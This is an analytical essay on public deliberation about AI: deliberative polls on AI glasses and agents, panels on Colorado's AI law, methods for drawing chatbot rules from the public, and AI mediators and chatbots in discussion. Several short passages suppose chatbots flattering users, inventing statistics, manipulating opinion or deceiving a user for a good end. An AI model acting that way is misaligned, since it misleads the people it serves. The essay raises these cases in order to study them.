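| Statement, shortened | Mainly expresses | Before | After | Change |
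|---|---|---|---|---|
| My glasses should decide by themselves what to record | Want | 3.12 | 2.35 | −0.76 |
| My glasses should decide, but ask me first | Want | 5.57 | 5.61 | +0.04 |
| My glasses should record only when I tell them to | Want | 7.95 | 8.59 | +0.64 |
| There should be no rules for use in public | Judgment | 4.24 | 3.20 | −1.04 |
| There should be no rules for use at work or school | Judgment | 3.42 | 2.29 | −1.13 |
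| There should be no rules for use in private | Judgment | 5.40 | 5.14 | −0.26 |
| Workplaces and schools should decide about use there | Judgment | 6.53 | 7.83 | +1.30 |
| Governments should decide about use in public | Judgment | 4.05 | 4.25 | +0.20 |
| Glasses will help me do what I want in daily life | Belief | 4.30 | 4.82 | +0.52 |
| Glasses will help me do what I need to do at work | Belief | 4.72 | 4.71 | −0.01 |
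| Glasses are valuable for learning office jobs | Belief | 5.43 | 6.02 | +0.59 |

The three changes of more than one point all concern rules, but ratings of many other proposals about rules hardly changed, such as letting the AI assistant on the glasses decide. Ignoring direction, the average change was 0.50 points for the 6 wants, 0.43 for the 21 judgments and 0.36 for the 6 beliefs. These averages are too close, and the sorting of items into the three kinds too rough, to show that deliberation affects one kind of opinion more than another.

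The sorting is rough because even the statements about "my" glasses involve other people. Participants objected that glasses that record continuously would disrespect people who do not want to be recorded, and they also worried about leaks of their own data. A participant who lowered his rating may therefore have been judging what he owes to strangers or protecting himself. Elster's argument implies that the first reason is easier to give in public.

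After deliberation, participants distinguished more sharply between public settings, where glasses affect others, and private ones, where they mostly do not. They rated having no rules 1.16 points higher for private settings than for public ones before deliberation, and 1.95 points higher afterwards. Similarly, participants in the 2023 forum came to care more about whether people knew what a chatbot was doing. Both changes depend on who else the technology affects, so they more likely reflect judgments than tastes.

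### More agreement on rules than on who writes them

Deliberation reduced "don't know" answers, as it had in 2023, but people who newly formed an opinion did not always choose the same side. On glasses that decide by themselves what to record, opposition rose by 18 percentage points while support fell by only 2, so most of the net increase came from falls in "don't know" and in the middle answer. People who already had an opinion probably lowered their ratings too. The average rating fell to 2.35. If the averages leave out "don't know" answers, it would have fallen only to about 2.8 even if everyone who newly formed an opinion had given the lowest possible rating.

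Participants who formed an opinion during deliberation barely changed the balance of opinion on glasses that ask first. Among all participants who gave a rating, 48.5 percent were in favor before deliberation and 48.1 percent afterwards, while 34.5 percent were opposed before and 34.4 percent afterwards. When participants who gave no rating are included, support rose from 41.3 to 46.0 percent, because more people gave a rating after deliberation.

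Among participants with an opinion on rules for glasses in public places, the share who rejected having no rules rose from 52 to 65 percent. Opinion on whether governments should decide became more evenly divided, with support rising from 35 to 40 percent and opposition falling from 55 to 48 percent. This could be clarified disagreement, since participants agreed more that some rules should exist but remained split over whether governments should write them. To confirm it, researchers would need to know whether participants' positions on government also came to match their reasons, such as the distrust of its motives and competence that many expressed in the discussions.

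Some answers seem to conflict. By the end, 67.9 percent of all participants thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms, and 64.5 percent opposed having no rules, so at least 32 percent held both views. They may have thought of social norms as rules, wanted people to choose freely and answer for any misuse, or agreed with each statement because it sounded reasonable.

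Stanford's report compares participants with the control group only before the event, when the two groups' average ratings differed on two proposals. It does not subtract the control group's changes from the participants' changes, although its introduction gives this as the reason for having a control group. In 2023, subtracting the German control group's change removed most of an apparent change in opinion on humanlike chatbots, so some of the changes in the table could also shrink.

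The report compares ratings by where participants lived and how much education they had, but not by political party, and it gives no standard deviations. City, suburban and rural participants differed significantly on ten proposals before deliberation and two afterwards. Participants with different levels of education differed significantly on one proposal before and seven afterwards. On these tests, differences by place seem to have narrowed and differences by education seem to have widened, although no two groups differed significantly in pairwise comparisons.

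Participants learned more about terms than about how AI works. The share who could identify what "frontier AI" means rose from 51 to 79 percent, but only 13 percent could say what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. A better understanding of the technology is therefore unlikely to explain the large changes in their views on rules. A more plausible explanation is what others said about privacy, or about students cheating with the glasses.

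### A poll and two panels on Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. The law, which has been disputed ever since, would require developers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of discrimination by algorithms. The legislature delayed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Government Technology. Citizens and organized interests both deliberated about the law, but in very different ways.

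In a deliberative poll in October 2025, citizens discussed proposals on AI in the workplace, health care and housing, on consumers' rights, and on the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, according to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. People's views on proposals like these are mostly judgments rather than personal preferences, because few people want a hiring algorithm for themselves, but anyone might have to apply for a job through one.

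With samples of this size, researchers can detect only fairly large effects on a single proposal. If individual ratings change with a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference-in-differences is significant at the 5 percent level only if it exceeds

1.96 × 3 × √(1/202 + 1/273) = 0.55 points nationally

1.96 × 3 × √(1/52 + 1/67) = 1.09 points in Colorado

The largest significant effect on any rating in the 2023 forum was 1.15 points. An effect of the usual size could therefore easily go undetected in the Colorado sample, and a nonsignificant result there would not show that deliberation had no effect.

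Changes in the gap between the parties are even harder to detect. If 80 Democrats and 80 Republicans took part nationally, with 110 of each in the control group, the gap on a single proposal would have to close by about 1.2 points more than among controls to be detectable. In the American polls that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed, the gap closed by an average of 0.31 points. Pooling many proposals helps, but less than recruiting more people, because each person's answers tend to be related.

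Organized interests met in panels that had to produce recommendations. The first, the Colorado AI Impact Task Force, finished its work at the start of 2025. According to Byte Back, its members had formed two coalitions, one of public interest groups and one of technology industry groups, and found little to agree on. They identified some areas where they might eventually agree, but their discussion of those areas showed that they were still deeply divided.

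Governor Jared Polis then formed the AI Policy Working Group to propose changes to the law (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The group, whose members included the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, unanimously backed a new framework in March 2026.

The Colorado working group voted unanimously on a subject that had split an earlier panel. This may not mean that its members' views converged, because they had reasons to settle that had little to do with what they thought was right. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes criticism of the law from the Trump administration and claims that the law was driving away companies, including Palantir, which had just moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The law was also due to take effect in less than four months. A consumer advocate who still preferred the original law might have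 accepted a weaker one to avoid losing it altogether, and a company's representative might have accepted a duty in return for an exemption.

Members who had made such a deal might still have disagreed in a private poll. Their vote is a good guide to what can pass, since everyone has agreed to support it. But the first panel's open division may be better evidence of its members' judgments than the second panel's unanimity.

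Interest-group representatives also have to defend any change of position to the organizations that sent them, whereas randomly chosen citizens in a deliberative poll can change their minds privately. If the two groups reached different results on Colorado's law, that difference in accountability could be a cause, as could the rules of discussion or the pressure to agree.

### Who chooses the questions

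Organizers of company-sponsored forums use several safeguards against bias. Outsiders, including the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics in India, checked the industry-wide forum's briefing materials for balance. The wearables forum's materials gave arguments for and against each proposal, and participants could question a chatbot that drew its answers only from those materials. Stanford publishes the results, so a sponsor cannot suppress unfavorable ones.

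As in 2023, these safeguards protect the answers better than they protect the choice of questions. Meta looks for topics that are significant, pose real dilemmas and concern more than one product. These criteria are reasonable, but Meta applies them itself. Every proposal about what an agent should remember or disclose assumes that companies will build agents and that people will use them. A participant who thinks companies should not sell an agent that handles money can rate every version low, but the results will then show which version the public dislikes least.

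The sponsors had commercial reasons for asking. In its announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised that the forum would improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want, and that it would build trust and support industry standards. Market research is a legitimate reason to study preferences, but if users say they will accept medical agents with an approval button, a company could easily present that finding as evidence that selling those agents is right.

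Some people and organizations had more than one role in the industry-wide forum. The Collective Intelligence Project advised the forum, helped to check its materials and ran the survey that informed it. Some of those who vetted the materials later answered participants' questions as experts. People who know the materials well can explain them, but if they overlook an argument, participants may not hear it from the panel either. Stanford says its panels consist of competing experts, while Meta, in its general account of its forums, calls the panelists "industry experts".

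Participants mostly thought the process was fair. In the wearables forum, more than 90 percent agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, and a majority thought it tried to ensure that the group considered opposing arguments. But 20 percent agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The question concerned the discussion software, and participants could hardly have judged whether somebody had left an important proposal off the agenda.

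Meta and Stanford have responded to criticism of what happens after a forum. When they announced the 2024 results, they promised more information about how Meta uses forum results, calls to update past participants, and support for independent researchers who study the data. Meta has since said that its metaverse forum led to a tool that helps creators mute harmful speech. On its page about the 2024 forum, updated in March 2026, Meta does not name any product decision that resulted from that forum. It connects participants' support for personalized agents to its plans for "personal superintelligence", a far more ambitious product than the agents they discussed.

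The organizers have planned a second industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. In August, the list of technology polls in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* still included only the 2025 one. *Understanding AI Adoption* also contained an invitation to a July symposium about what leads people to adopt AI and what stands in their way. This framing presents reluctance as an obstacle, though it may be a considered judgment.

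A government can ask the public questions that companies are unlikely to ask, such as whether to tax them. In May 2026, California invited residents to take a survey on the economic effects of AI, and it planned video discussions among a representative random group for June. The Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an opinion piece written from inside the program, describes choices such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining, and whether to tax the AI industry or protect the state's lead in it. Like the companies, California is not a neutral host, because it benefits from the industry's success.

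Many Americans distrust both kinds of organizer. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a collapse of confidence in the federal government and in technology executives, and cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either to handle AI safeguards. A reader commenting on the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement of its partnership with the forum objected that people already distrust the companies involved. Participants who share this distrust may discount good arguments in the briefing, and people outside the forum who share it may ignore the results.

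*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop, a question that none of the company forums put to participants. Independence would make that question easier to ask, but it would also leave the assembly without a sponsor able to carry out its answer. Meta, by contrast, can change its own products as soon as a forum ends.

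## Discussion as a way to write rules for language models

After a forum, someone has to turn the participants' answers into instructions that a model can follow. One way to use such instructions is constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. The developer writes a constitution, which is a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model uses these principles to choose between pairs of replies, and the developer trains the chatbot on those choices. The wording of a principle can therefore affect many replies that the people who approved it never saw.

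Since 2023, several projects have drawn such principles from the public, some with discussion and some without.

### What a rating, a rule and a value tell a developer

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. Suppose the chatbot gives her a bulleted list of viewpoints, and a participant objects. In the table, the rating and the rule are invented, but the value paraphrases one that a participant gave.

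| What the participant provides | Example | What the developer learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rating | 3 out of 10 | She dislikes this reply | Whether the content, the tone or the length put her off |
| Rule | The AI should stay neutral on abortion | What she thinks every reply should do | Whether a list of viewpoints is neutral, and whether refusing to answer would be better |
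| Reasoned value | Help the girl find people with more life experience who can give her perspective | What a good reply would contain, and why a list falls short | Whether others accept this value, and when another should come first |

A developer who saw only the participant's rating might shorten the list, but if he also knew the value behind the rating, he could have the chatbot ask the girl whom she trusts. The participant might still dislike that reply, because people cannot always say in advance what they will like.

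Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, tested how well stated criteria predict preferences. About 1,000 people ranked chatbot replies, then rated and wrote criteria for a good reply to each prompt. In a second study, the researchers scored new replies by these criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it about 75 percent of the time.

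### What votes produce without discussion

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote a constitution from the votes of 1,002 American adults, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on up to 30 statements before adding one, so they saw other people's ideas but did not discuss them.

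The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and a statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 98 percent of the larger group and 65 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 87 percent support overall but scores only

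0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64

A second statement, with 86 and 85 percent support, has slightly less support overall but scores 0.73. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection by letting either group block a statement. Neither share can exceed 1, so at least 72 percent of each group had to agree. But a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group could not block a statement this way.

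The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. This suggests that public input can change a model without any discussion. It does not show that the model follows each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had yet to investigate whether models do.

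Participants mostly agreed with each other from the start. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. As in the company forums, discussion could have added little agreement on most proposals.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI began with replies instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested.

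The survey asked people to rank replies by their own preference, but OpenAI used the answers to revise rules for everyone. A participant may rank an erotic story first because he would enjoy it, without considering whether a chatbot should write one for anybody who asks. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh such replies against children's safety, and that better methods would give people more time to deliberate. In a group discussion, a parent might have raised the concern about children. OpenAI says in a later statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is still investing in collective alignment.

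### Discussing borderline replies

People who would be outvoted may notice harms that others miss. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) therefore had members of four American communities discuss chatbot replies. The 44 participants met online in eight focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023, with two groups each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

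The Google DeepMind researchers first asked experts on hateful speech to list themes for each community, such as hints that Latino people are in the country illegally. They then used a language model to write both sides of conversations on these themes between a hostile user and a chatbot, and picked conversations that were neither plainly harmless nor plainly toxic. Participants each rated six to nine of these from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and wrote down their reasons. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion. The researchers turned the discussions into rules, had experts on the communities review them, and compared them with three sets of rules from developers.

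Borderline replies are useful to discuss because people have to say where a rule stops. Two participants may agree that a chatbot must not be racist but disagree about a reply that answers a loaded question with accurate crime statistics. By discussing the reply, they can find out whether they disagree about the likely effect of the statistics or about how much the user's motive matters.

The written reasons could also help show what discussion contributed. If a consideration behind a rule appears in nobody's written answers, it must have come from the discussion or from the people who wrote and reviewed the rules. To find out whether participants also changed their judgments, researchers would need to have them rate the same replies again afterwards.

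People may speak more freely in a group drawn from their own community. For example, a woman may be more willing to describe an insult to other women. But separate groups can't settle conflicts between their demands and those of other communities, and discussion among like-minded members may make their views more extreme, an effect called group polarization.

Forty-four people can reveal which concerns exist but not how common they are. *CALMA* (2025) separates finding out which values a model should take into account from deciding where it should stand on each. Focus groups suit the first task better. Even for that task, *CALMA* notes that participants in STELA judged samples that researchers had selected on themes chosen in advance. Someone who worried more about privacy than about insults would have had little reason to mention privacy.

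More recent work has applied the idea to testing models. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which cites STELA as a precedent, combines data from community members with experts' views to develop tests for healthcare chatbots. These tests can show whether a chatbot's replies serve its users, which a developer cannot learn from a list of rules alone.

### From answers to a policy

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tried to combine an exchange of views with a much larger sample. They wrote guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each set took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans, in five steps:

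1. Between 250 and 300 people learn about the issue on Remesh, a platform for text discussions. They answer open questions and vote on one another's answers.
2. Software picks the answers with the broadest support, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, drafts clauses from them. The organizers keep 7 to 15 clauses.
3. Experts suggest corrections, and the organizers revise the draft.
4. Another 250 to 300 people comment on the draft and give reasons for and against it. The organizers revise it again.
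5. A further 1,000 people read the policy and the reasons, then vote on each clause and on the whole.

In the second step, an answer's score is its support in the least supportive group:

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

Here each a is the share of one demographic group that agrees. If the two groups in the Polis example were demographic groups, the two statements would score 0.65 and 0.85. Any group, however small, can keep the score low. These early scores are partly guesses, because participants see only a fraction of the answers and software predicts how they would vote on the rest. In the last step, people vote on every clause themselves.

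| Policy | Overall support | Least supportive group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | 85% | 77% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | 87% | 72% |

Majorities of both parties supported all three policies. This is an achievement for guidelines on vaccines, though the parties were still 15 points apart. A high minimum level of support means that none of the groups compared mostly objects, but their enthusiasm can still differ widely.

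It is hard to tell how much of this support came from the dialogue. Experts supplied some of the content, including doctors who suggested ranking medical sources from the guidelines of medical societies down to individual doctors' opinions. The resulting clause in the medical policy had only 64 percent support. Konya and colleagues also list impersonal interaction as a limitation, since participants exchange text through the platform and never get to know one another. Participants therefore see other people's positions and reasons but have little chance to question them.

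A successor project, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), used two such dialogues to develop objectives for chatbots that deal with mental health. Participants saw specific examples of chatbot behavior, then named outcomes a chatbot should aim for, outcomes it should avoid, and moral limits on how it may do so. Separating these can reveal a disagreement that a single rule would hide. For example, two people may both want to prevent suicide, but only one would let a chatbot deceive a user to do it.

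### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and his coauthors wanted to learn what underlies people's first answers. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions to a chatbot: the girl's question about abortion, a parent's about a son who refuses to do his homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

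A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Some began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot could then ask what they pay attention to when making such a choice, when they had last acted on the value, or whom they admired for living by it. It summarized their answers on a "values card", a short list of things to look for when choosing. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

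Participants next read three stories that GPT-4 had written about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in a given situation. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with another concern. Where most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values and 100 arrows.

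One of these arrows bears on the disputed reply, since participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. Someone who likes lists can still accept this, because participants are asked which value should guide the chatbot, not which reply they enjoy. Their answers are therefore closer to judgments than OpenAI's rankings are.

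The researchers used PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. It counts indirect support. If people find value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, then C also benefits from A's support. In the abortion case, the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people's answers came in, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without appointed experts, though the evidence concerns only one value on one question.

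The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, but a good story can persuade people that either a change or its opposite is wise. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. They could test for this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change.

The interview may also leave out what people disagree about. Suppose a man starts with "Abortion is murder" and ends with a card about finding wise mentors. A supporter of abortion rights can endorse that card because it leaves out the man's view of abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues would say that the conflict was largely illusory, because a slogan is not a value. Participants who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say that the process captured what they cared about, which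 supports this view. But the man may still object if the chatbot sends the girl to a mentor who recommends an abortion.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

These projects produced rules, but most did not measure how participants' views of those rules changed. Konya and colleagues asked some questions twice. After the first two dialogues, more participants thought that the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions, but this question did not measure their views on what an assistant should do. In the final dialogue, support for the policy rose after participants had evaluated its clauses one by one. Reading the clauses could explain this rise without any exchange between participants, and there was no control group. Each dialogue had its own participants, so the researchers could not follow one person from the first answers to the finished policy.

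In the moral graph study, 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. Almost nine in ten thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. These answers suggest normative meta-consensus. But they are self-reports, given after a median of 15 minutes with a chatbot and its stories, and nobody had asked participants beforehand how much they respected people who disagreed with them.

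Hitzig and her coauthors unintentionally came close to a before-and-after design in their second study. In it, 685 people from the original survey returned to rank replies to prompts they had already seen. But most of the replies were new, so the rankings cannot show whether anyone had changed their mind. If the replies had been the same, the study would have shown how much preferences change over time without discussion.

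### Agreement on wording and agreement on cases

A general rule can win broad support because people interpret it differently. One principle in the public's constitution is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and Klingefjord and colleagues cite it as an example of how voting rewards vague statements. Almost nobody would vote against it, even though it gives a model very little guidance.

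More specific wording has the same problem to a lesser degree. For example, 86 percent supported the vaccine policy's clause that an AI assistant should address questions about vaccine safety objectively, with data from trusted sources. People who think vaccines are safe and people who doubt it can both support this clause until they see an actual reply, because the first group may expect reassurance and the second may expect warnings.

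People can agree with rules that conflict. In a vaccine dialogue with 273 people, an estimated 55 percent agreed that when there is no medical consensus, the AI should give users all the available information, and an estimated 55 percent agreed that it should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. If both estimates are right, at least 10 percent agreed with both. Participants could do this because they voted on each answer separately. They also compared some answers in pairs, but choosing the better of two doesn't require rejecting the other.

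Huang and colleagues say they left the model to make trade-offs when principles conflicted. Their model with the public's constitution was more likely to explain that the moon landing was real, but also more likely to decline to give political opinions. They think the constitution's emphasis on objectivity probably caused both. Some people who voted for objectivity may have wanted more facts about political disputes instead of more refusals.

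Summaries can hide disagreement as well. One prompt in the study by Hitzig and colleagues came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them legally. On average, participants favored a reply that states a clear moral objection, but they also favored one that keeps a neutral, nonjudgmental tone. The researchers published a full list of criteria and a short version with up to four compatible ones. The short version for this prompt includes neither of these criteria, so a developer who used only that version would not know there was anything to dispute. A group could have discussed whether a chatbot can object without scolding, but these participants did not see the criteria others wrote.

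Researchers can measure the difference by asking the same people about a rule and about replies that it should cover. Suppose 90 of 100 people support the rule that a chatbot should stay neutral on abortion. They then read the bulleted list of viewpoints, and 50 say that it follows the rule while 50 say that it does not. The chance that two people picked at random agree is

On the rule: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

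On the reply: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50

If the split on the reply moved to 70 and 30 after a discussion, the second figure would rise to 0.58, even if support for the rule stayed the same. A vote on the rule could not detect this convergence on the case. If the split stayed even, the discussion might still have clarified the disagreement. One side might say that neutrality means giving every view equal space, and the other that it means keeping out of the girl's decision. The developer would then know that the rule needs to define neutrality, and that either definition will disappoint about half the people.

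## When an AI mediates, replaces or simulates the discussion

Researchers can use AI to study deliberation without one of its parts, such as the briefing papers or the other participants. Some have used language models to pass views between people who never talk, some have replaced the other participants with a chatbot, and some have simulated the whole panel.

### A mediator between people who never talk

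The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group can agree on. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately before proposing terms. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. They discussed public policy, for example whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

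1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
3. Participants rate and rank the best drafts, and their real votes decide the winner.
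4. Each participant privately criticizes the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and again predicts which ones the group will like.
5. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the new winner and the old one.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that the simulated election in the second step contributed most to people's endorsement. Participants received no briefing papers and heard no experts.

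To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but participants still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers controlled for length. The result shows that the AI had a modest advantage over amateurs in writing statements that participants support.

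Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, so aiming for endorsement apparently did not make them bland in these small groups. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that blandness could become a problem in much larger groups.

The criticisms also helped. In a separate test, 245 people wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the ones revised without the criticisms.

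### Endorsing a statement without changing one's mind

Participants also rated their own positions on claims such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the session. These ratings are mostly judgments, and they changed less than one might expect from the support for the group's statements.

| What participants reported | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The final group statement expresses my view better than my original paragraph | Support for a text | 66.6% of the time |
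| My view moved closer to the group's | Change in own view, as reported | 30.1% of the time |
| My view did not change | Change in own view, as reported | 60.3% of the time |
| All members on the same side of the issue | Judgments | 22.8% of groups before, 38.6% after |

At least 27 percent of the time (66.6 + 60.3 − 100, from the first and third results), people said both that their view had not changed and that the group's statement expressed it best. They may have found better words for what they already thought. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because they consider it the outcome of a fair process, even if they don't fully agree with it.

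The researchers measured changes in position by subtracting the share of a group on one side from the share on the other. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4 to 1 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person who switches to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

The score depends only on how many people are on each side, regardless of how strongly they hold their views. Suppose five people rate a claim 3, 3, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. If every rating rises by one point, the two opponents become neutral and the score rises from 20 to 60, but the ratings are as spread out as before. A higher score can therefore come from a uniform shift as well as from convergence.

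Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce the effect. When another 372 people rated one another's paragraphs instead of a group statement, their agreement did not change. The researchers recruited these people separately instead of assigning them at random, which weakens the comparison. The effect apparently did not require an AI. In an exploratory analysis, positions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, and those mediators had no criticisms to work with.

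The most likely cause is therefore the shared statement. Someone who reads a group statement can see what the members have in common without having to work it out from four separate opinions. She can also see where the group stands, which could lead her to conform. Support for the initial majority did grow more often than support for the minority. But people whose group saw more statements on the majority's side did not move further toward the majority, which counts against simple pressure to conform.

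The researchers then recruited 200 people, representative of the UK population, for three weekly sessions. Separate groups often moved in the same direction. The share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share who wanted to make entry easier for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no experts or briefing papers, so any new facts had to come from the participants or the model.

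A critique in Communications of the ACM objects that "isolated, machine-mediated interaction" is not deliberation, which must also explore conflicting ideas. The participants exchanged reasons through the mediator, but they could not question one another. A group statement could also describe a disagreement clearly instead of playing it down. Participants' votes on the text and their ratings cannot show whether they understood their disagreements better afterwards.

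### A chatbot in place of other participants

A person who talks to a chatbot gets information and replies but does not hear from other citizens. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people discussed topics from earlier deliberative polls with a language model for ten minutes on average. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone, and they suggested that participants open by asking for help exploring their own views.

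About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on American politics and 1.30 points on chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of that movement probably comes from people answering inconsistently.

The average changes tended to match those in the original polls. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong about 2 times in 100 for the political proposals and 1 time in 100 for those about chatbots. This is good evidence that the two are related, but it doesn't show that the relationship is close. The researchers found no such relationship in the control group, whose members had chatted about travel.

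Nearly all the proposals are about what governments should do or how chatbots should behave, so the study mostly measured judgments. Its results suggest that, even without other participants, information and arguments can move average judgments in much the same direction as a full deliberative poll. This fits the findings from the Bloomfield Track jury, whose members changed their minds most before the formal discussion.

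Other people may matter more for bringing opponents closer. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls, but did not change detectably after the conversations with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. Participants also steered the conversations, and a Republican who never asks how Democrats see an issue may not find out. But a poll lasts much longer than a ten-minute chatbot conversation and supplies balanced briefing papers, so the lack of other people may not explain the difference in results.

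### Whether a deliberative poll is a good standard

Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence their users. People who disagree about policy may still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change minds, because its participants learn about the issue, hear opposing views and respond to reasons. If a model moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, the researchers take this as initial evidence that the model's influence is legitimate.

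This argument depends on the process, but the test compares only the results. A chatbot that flattered its users or invented statistics could shift average opinion the same way as a balanced briefing and score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a match does not show that the same thing changed people's minds in both cases, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

The standard is especially uncertain for questions about AI. About half of the proposals come from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum, which had few statistically significant effects, so many of the shifts a model is supposed to match may be partly noise. Results also differed between countries, so a model that matched the Spanish poll on humanlike chatbots would not have matched the German one.

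Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the poll, and chatbots have changed a lot since 2023. A model might have better information than the poll's participants did. If a model and a poll move opinion in opposite directions, someone should read the conversations to find out why. Even if both move it in the same direction, the model may have manipulated people.

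### Being asked for reasons by a machine

A chatbot can also ask questions instead of supplying information. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a discussion platform that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab works on. In the "Socratic" condition, an AI prompted people to give arguments for their position.

The first experiment was about gun regulation based on mental health. People with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after writing down their reflections or using an AI that either helped them manage their emotions or corrected their grammar. So being questioned moderated extreme positions more than reflecting alone did, even though no other citizen took part.

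The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the change was not limited to their survey answers. But this comparison cannot show whether the questions moderated people more than private reflection would have.

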